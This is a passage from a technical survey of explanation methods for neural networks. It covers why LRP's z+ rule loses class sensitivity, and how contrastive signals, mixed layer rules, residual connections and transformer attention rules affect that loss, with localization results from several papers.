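Each layer multiplies a difference between the two outer neurons, $(1, 0, -1)$, by 0.6, and a difference between the middle neuron and the outer ones, $(1, -2, 1)$, by only 0.1. The table shows the softmax-gradient signals at each layer for the three classes, which have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each signal is scaled so that its own class's neuron starts at 1.

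| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.667, −0.333) | (−0.875, 1, −0.125) | (−0.778, −0.222, 1) |
| 1 | (0.433, −0.067, −0.367) | (−0.275, 0.100, 0.175) | (−0.522, −0.022, 0.544) |
| 2 | (0.243, −0.007, −0.237) | (−0.140, 0.010, 0.130) | (−0.319, −0.002, 0.321) |
| 3 | (0.144, −0.001, −0.144) | (−0.082, 0.001, 0.081) | (−0.192, 0.000, 0.192) |

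After three layers, all three signals are close to multiples of $(1, 0, -1)$. Removing the negative values and scaling the maximum to 1 gives the second and third classes practically the same heatmap, which highlights only the third input, although the second class began with all its positive relevance on the middle neuron. Contrast therefore preserves only the distinction between the first class and the other two, whereas the plain z+ maps of this network approach $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ for every class.

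Real layers are much wider. If they shrink many zero-sum directions at similar rates, as matrices with random weights would, a single direction needs far more layers to dominate. This may be why contrast works on the networks people have tried. Subtracting the mean from each random starting vector, so that its entries sum to zero, would let the CSC test measure how quickly a single direction takes over. Sixt and colleagues did not subtract the mean, so the shared pattern dominates their cosines.

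In convolutional layers, once the pattern across channels has collapsed at each position, contrast can still make relevance positive at the zebra's positions and negative at the elephant's. That is enough for the Pointing Game, but contrast can't restore differences within a patch, which may be why contrastive maps for similar classes still look alike.

Contrastive and softmax-gradient starting signals make it easier to see which of several objects supports a class, an improvement that appears on several networks and datasets. The improvement is likely to be much smaller when the classes are similar, such as two breeds of cat.

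### Contrasting a class with its rivals in later work

Later researchers kept the idea of a contrast but mostly applied it to methods other than the z+ rule. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* came first, and it adapts Grad-CAM to answer "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q another class that the user picks. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that explanations of a single class are insufficient because features that matter for one class may matter for others too. Their answer is to start the backward pass from the softmax probability of the target instead of its logit. The gradient of softmax then supplies the weights, as it does for Iwana and colleagues:

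$$\nabla p_t = p_t \Big( \nabla y_t - \sum_j p_j \nabla y_j \Big).$$

The result is the explanation for the target minus an average over all classes, weighted by probability.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found the approach intuitive and efficient but criticized the evidence. All the results used class probability as the measure, and the review considers it obvious that a pass starting from the probability would outperform one starting from the logit on that measure. The same concern applies to the patch tests of Iwana and colleagues. The review accepts the original study's lack of a large comparison with other contrastive methods, because many of those methods look for ways to change an image into another class or work only on simple data such as MNIST. *DiffCAM Data Driven Saliency Maps by Capturing Feature Differences* (2025) uses no starting signal. It compares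 the features of an image with those of a reference group, which can be one rival class, all other classes, or other images of the same class.

In language processing, the alternatives are usually words or labels. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, project a text classifier's internal representation to keep only the features that separate two labels. They can then tell which label a word is useful for, and against which alternative. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies the idea to next-word prediction in GPT-2. Given the text "Can you stop the dog from", the model predicts "barking". The ordinary gradient times the input usually gives the most weight to the last word before the prediction, whatever the prediction is. Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" or "walking"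 gives more specific answers, which depend on the alternative. The choice of alternative matters even more in a language model than in a classifier with a fixed list of classes, because a language model has tens of thousands of possible next words, most of which fit the grammar of the sentence equally badly.

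## Different rules in different layers, residual networks and transformers

Contrastive starting signals change only what enters the backward pass. Another remedy changes the transition matrices, but only in the layers near the output. The user applies a signed rule in those layers, either the z-rule or LRP-epsilon with a small $\epsilon$, and the z+ rule or alpha2-beta1 in the convolutions below. By 2019 many LRP users had adopted this mixture because its heatmaps looked better, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to test that impression with measurements.

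### Why the mixture helps

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. If we leave out the pooling layers, the mixture with the z+ rule gives the heatmap

$$r_0 = Z_1^+ \cdots Z_{13}^+ \; Z_{14} Z_{15} Z_{16} \, r_n ,$$

where the last three matrices have entries of both signs. The signed matrices keep the difference between the classes, most of which the z+ rule probably loses in the dense layers. Since the z-rule is equivalent to the gradient times the input, the relevance that reaches the top of the convolutions is each neuron's activation times the gradient of the chosen logit, which varies from class to class.

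The z-rule produces noise that grows with depth, but it produces little over three layers. The convolutions then pass the relevance down through non-negative matrices, which can't amplify the noise.

Some users add a third rule, the flat rule, near the network's input. It gives every input of a neuron the same share of its relevance, whatever the input's activation or weight. In the first layer, it smooths the map only slightly. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues extended it to all the convolutions, they got a coarse map much like a class activation map.

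### Tiger cat against Bernese mountain dog

On the photograph with a cat and a dog, applying the same rule in every layer of VGG-16 produced maps that looked almost the same for "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog". Using different rules in different layers produced maps that changed with the class and gave negative relevance to features that contradicted it. When the alpha-beta rule was extended to the upper layers, the maps no longer localized the object. VGG-16 had learned to treat a dog as evidence against "cat", even though each of its training images had only one label.

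This was a judgment by eye on a few photographs. The numerical evidence is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the bounding boxes of the class. By this measure, the z-rule and the z+ rule ranked in opposite orders on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also report a version that gives small objects more weight. It multiplies the share by the ratio of image area to box area, so a map that spreads its relevance evenly scores 1.

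| Map | PASCAL VOC, share | PASCAL VOC, weighted | ImageNet, share | ImageNet, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule everywhere | 48.0% | 2.13 | 63.2% | 1.35 |
| z+ rule everywhere | 40.3% | 1.49 | 69.9% | 1.61 |
| Mixture with z+ | 53.9% | 2.66 | 69.0% | 1.70 |
| Mixture with alpha2-beta1 and a flat first layer | 53.2% | 2.72 | 71.4% | 1.90 |

On PASCAL VOC, the mixture with z+ put 13.6 percentage points more of its relevance in the correct bounding boxes than the z+ rule alone. For objects that cover at most a quarter of the image, the share was 30.6% with the mixture and 16.3% with z+ alone. On ImageNet, the mixture had a slightly lower unweighted share than z+ alone, as one would expect if its main benefit is telling objects apart. It did better there only for smaller objects.

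The box score has a blind spot. A map that marks the right region gets full credit whatever it shows inside that region.

### Scores for a swapped class

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues later ran the random-logit test on mixtures of rules in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, using up to 640 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They compared Excitation Backprop, which is the z+ rule in every layer, with a preset that uses LRP-epsilon in the dense layers and the z+ rule in the convolutions. Before explaining a network, they "canonized" it by merging each batch normalization layer into a neighboring linear layer without changing the network's output. In the table, a score of 1 means that the class made no difference to the explanation.

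| Network | z+ rule everywhere | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

The mixture made the maps depend on the class in all four networks. Reversed signs probably don't explain the drop, because they would have lowered the scores of the plain z+ rule too.

Pahde and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects by choosing among 28 possible answers. They applied the z+ rule in every linear layer except the first, and the similarity was between 0.98 and 1.00.

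They also tuned LRP-gamma on VGG-13, trying six values of $\gamma$ in each of four groups of layers (early, middle and late convolutions, and dense layers). They ran every combination with and without canonization, 2,592 settings in all. The random-logit score depended most on $\gamma$ in the dense layers, while the stability of the maps under small changes to the image depended most on $\gamma$ in the early convolutions. High values in the early convolutions also gave less noisy maps. These results support the mixture's use of different rules for different purposes across the layers, but each quality measure favored a different setting, so the search didn't produce a single best one.

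Canonization raised the random-logit score for several networks and improved localization. Pahde and colleagues suggest, as in the shared-evidence argument, that maps focused on the object will look more alike across classes.

### What the mixture leaves collapsed

Sixt and colleagues ran their CSC test, which sends random relevance vectors back through the network, on the mixtures with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$. On VGG-16, the vectors kept distinct directions through the dense layers and began to align as soon as they reached the convolutional layers, where the alpha-beta rule applies. When they randomized the network's weights, the mixture's maps changed mainly in how strongly they marked each region, while the image structure within each region stayed the same.

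A simplified formula shows why. Suppose that the collapse is complete at each position but that relevance hardly moves between positions. The dense layers read a grid of 7 by 7 positions, so the heatmap for class $k$ is

$$r_0 \approx \sum_{p=1}^{49} m_k(p)\, c_p .$$

Here $m_k(p)$ is the total relevance at position $p$ for class $k$, and $c_p$ is a pattern of pixels around that position, determined by the image and the lower layers. The class affects only the 49 numbers $m_k(p)$, which can be positive or negative.

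That is enough to separate a zebra from an elephant, but not to show different details for each class. Under complete local collapse, any class with positive relevance at a position would show the same fine detail there. Stripes in the fur on a map for "Tiger Cat" are therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the stripes for that class.

The signed rule applies to fewer layers in ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer. Before that layer, global average pooling averages each channel over the 7 by 7 positions of the last convolutional layer. Sixt and colleagues point out that the gradient passed back through this average is identical at every position.

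The z-rule multiplies the gradient by the activations, which do vary from place to place. Leaving out the bias, the total relevance at position $p$ is

$$R_p = \frac{1}{49} \sum_c a_{pc}\, w_{ck},$$

where $a_{pc}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at that position and $w_{ck}$ is its weight to class $k$. This is the class activation map, so the class still affects where the relevance is at this point. But the next few convolutions work on the same small grid, so the collapse still reaches the whole map, and Sixt and colleagues conclude that the mixture doesn't resolve it on ResNet-50.

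This seems to conflict with the ResNet-18 score of 0.70, since that network has the same pooling and also ends in a 7 by 7 grid. ResNet-18 is shallower, which may be part of the reason, and another possible reason follows from the contraction bound. Under the z+ rule, two relevance vectors that each sum to 1 can differ by at most 2 in L1-norm. A signed dense layer can produce relevance of +10 and −9, which also sums to 1, and two such vectors can differ by as much as 38. The convolutions shrink the difference at the same rate in both cases, but with the signed layer it can start up to 19 times larger relative to the shared pattern. So a mixture can remain sensitive to the class even though every layer below the switch still shrinks the difference. With enough convolutional layers, the difference would presumably still disappear.

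### Residual connections

Each residual block in a ResNet adds its input $h$, carried by the skip connection, to the output $g(h)$ of a branch of layers. In the backward pass, relevance splits at this sum between the branch and the skip connection, which passes its share back unmixed.

The following calculation is a simplified illustration, not a published result. Suppose that every neuron sends a share $s$ of its relevance along the skip path and $1-s$ through a branch with transition matrix $B$. The matrix of the block is then

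$$Z = s I + (1-s) B, \qquad \delta(Z) \le s + (1-s)\,\delta(B).$$

The identity matrix $I$ has a contraction coefficient of 1 because it leaves every difference unchanged. With $s = 0.5$ and a branch coefficient of 0.3, a block keeps at most 0.65 of the difference between two classes. The 16 residual blocks of ResNet-50 would together keep at most $0.65^{16}$, or about 0.001, of it. Without skip connections, the same branches would keep at most about $4 \times 10^{-9}$.

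| Share on the skip path | Factor per block | Factor after 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.000000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.57 |

Skip connections therefore slow the collapse, but they prevent it only if they carry nearly all the relevance. The bound also holds when the share differs between neurons, if $s$ is the largest share. In the ResNet-34 experiment by Binder and colleagues, the skip connection supplied most of the relevance in a late block, which suggests that $s$ can be well above one half.

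Both inputs to the calculation are guesses, and the earlier caveats about the contraction bound also apply. The CSC results on ResNet-50 are better evidence, because the z+ rule collapsed there despite the skip connections.

Shortcuts may help in DenseNet-121. Each layer in a dense block passes its activations directly to all later layers in the block, so relevance can bypass many layers at once. It was the only network in the study by Pahde and colleagues where the plain z+ rule scored clearly below 1, with 0.89 after canonization and 0.75 before it. But the uncanonized maps concentrated on small groups of pixels and did badly on the occlusion test, so the 0.75 probably reflects artifacts more than class sensitivity.

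### Attention rollout

A transformer doesn't process an image with sliding filters. ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each by a vector called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects the information from which the last layer computes the logits. In each attention layer, every token gathers information from all the others:

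$$O = A V, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{Q K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} \right).$$

The network computes the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ (queries, keys and values) from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. Entry $A_{ji}$ is the weight of token $i$ in the attention output for token $j$. Softmax makes every weight positive and each row sum to 1.

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation, and attention rollout uses them as one. As You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, describe it, the method starts with the identity matrix and multiplies by the attention matrix of each layer in turn:

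$$\tilde A^{(l)} = A^{(l)} \tilde A^{(l-1)} .$$

The row of the final product that belongs to the class token gives each patch a weight, and these weights form the heatmap.

Attention rollout is a product of non-negative matrices whose rows sum to 1, so the contraction bound applies with rows in place of columns. With more layers, the rows become more alike, and all tokens end up with similar weights on the input. This can happen quickly because a single attention layer connects every position to every other. Implementations often average each attention matrix with the identity to account for the skip connection, which corresponds to $s = 0.5$ in the residual calculation.

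The speed of the collapse hardly matters for class sensitivity, however, because the product doesn't depend on the class being explained. The network computes every attention matrix before the output layer turns the class token into logits, so an image's maps for "zebra" and "elephant" are identical, even in a network with a single attention layer. Randomizing the output layer wouldn't change the map either. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes both attention maps and rollout as not class-specific.

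To make the explanation depend on the class, Chefer and colleagues weight the attention matrices by the gradient of the requested class's score. Each layer's matrix then depends on the class, so the argument about one fixed matrix product no longer applies. But this method keeps only positive contributions, so it can't show evidence against a class.

### Signed relevance in attention layers

LRP for transformers starts from a logit, like ordinary LRP, so the backward pass begins with information about the class. Whether that information reaches the input depends on the rules for attention. The two main versions of the method treat the attention weights differently.

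Conservative propagation treats the matrix $A$ as a constant and sends all relevance through the values. A token's share of the relevance of output entry $O_{jp}$ is then

$$\frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{\sum_{i'} A_{ji'} V_{i'p}} .$$

Suppose a token gives weight 0.75 to a token with value 2 and weight 0.25 to a token with value −2. The output is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$, so the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The shares have both signs because the values do, even though the attention weights are positive.

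AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. In the example the values get 0.75 and −0.25, and the attention weights get the same amounts. The second half then has to pass back through softmax, for which they derive the rule

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \left( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \right),$$

where $x_i$ is an input to softmax and $s_i$ the corresponding output. The terms in the bracket add up to zero over all $i$, just as the softmax-gradient starting signal does. Each token gets credit for what it contributes beyond its share of the total, so the rule builds a small contrast between tokens into every attention layer.

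Both versions treat the scaling factor in layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector, as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues use LRP-epsilon for the linear layers in language models and LRP-gamma for those in vision transformers, where they found the noise much worse.

None of these rules produces a chain of non-negative matrices, so the theorem on such products doesn't apply. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that both versions can be implemented as a modified form of gradient times input. They are therefore close to the z-rule, which doesn't collapse. LRP-gamma moves toward the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows, so a user who raises $\gamma$ to get cleaner maps from a vision transformer may lose class information.

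Researchers disagree about which version is more faithful. You et al. compared the relevance of each word with the effect of deleting it from the input of the language model BERT on two sentiment datasets. Conservative propagation matched the deletion effects better, mainly because it skips softmax in the middle and late layers. But AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that insert or delete many words at once. To establish that either version is class-sensitive, one would also have to delete each word, record the effect on two classes, and check whether the relevance maps for those classes differ in the same way as the effects.

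### Localization on a vision transformer

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the rules on ViT-B/16 with 565 test images from 50 ImageNet classes. It scores each map by the share of its relevance that falls inside a pixel-accurate mask of the object, a stricter test than a bounding box. It also reports maximum sensitivity, which measures how much small changes to the image can alter the map.

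| Map | Relevance inside the mask | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 1.290 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 0.509 | 0.166 |
| LRP-gamma | 0.644 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.456 |
| Tuned variant of alpha2-beta1 | 0.711 | 0.729 |

Of the LRP rules, alpha2-beta1 gave the most stable maps and the poorest localization, and its maps changed least when the network's weights were randomized. This combination would occur if the rule lost much of the information from the upper layers, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The comparison isn't quite even, because alpha2-beta1 was kept at fixed settings while those of LRP-gamma and AttnLRP were chosen by grid search on 50 other images. LRP-gamma reached 0.644 with $\gamma = 2$, and AttnLRP got the same score with $\gamma = 0.05$ in the linear layers, so a strong preference for positive contributions wasn't necessary for that score.

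The tuned variant sends more of each neuron's relevance to its strongest inputs. This should also slow the collapse, because two neurons that each favor a few inputs are less likely to overlap. But its maps were less faithful than those of plain alpha2-beta1 on a test that covers the highest-ranked pixels first. AttnLRP did best on that test.

These scores have the usual weakness of ImageNet measurements, but the paper also reports the same test on PASCAL VOC. The best existing method there was the gradient-weighted attention method of Chefer and colleagues, which scored 0.413, although LRP-gamma and AttnLRP had beaten it on ImageNet. The tuned variant scored 0.459. The change in order is consistent with class sensitivity mattering more on images with several objects, but the datasets also differ in other ways, such as object size.

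None of the transformer scores above comes from a class swap. The closest is a grammar test in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, which uses sentences where a verb must agree with its subject. For BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, the paper explains the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "is" and "are", and measures how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject.

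This amounts to a contrastive starting signal, with one verb form as the class and the other as its rival. A class-insensitive method would have trouble finding the subject, so a good score is indirect evidence of class sensitivity. But swapping the two forms only reverses the sign of the map, so the swap can't test class sensitivity, and the score doesn't show whether the separate maps for "is" and "are" differ. For images, the random-logit test would directly measure whether the maps for different classes differ, and Quantus, which *Playing the Network Backward* used for its other scores, includes it.
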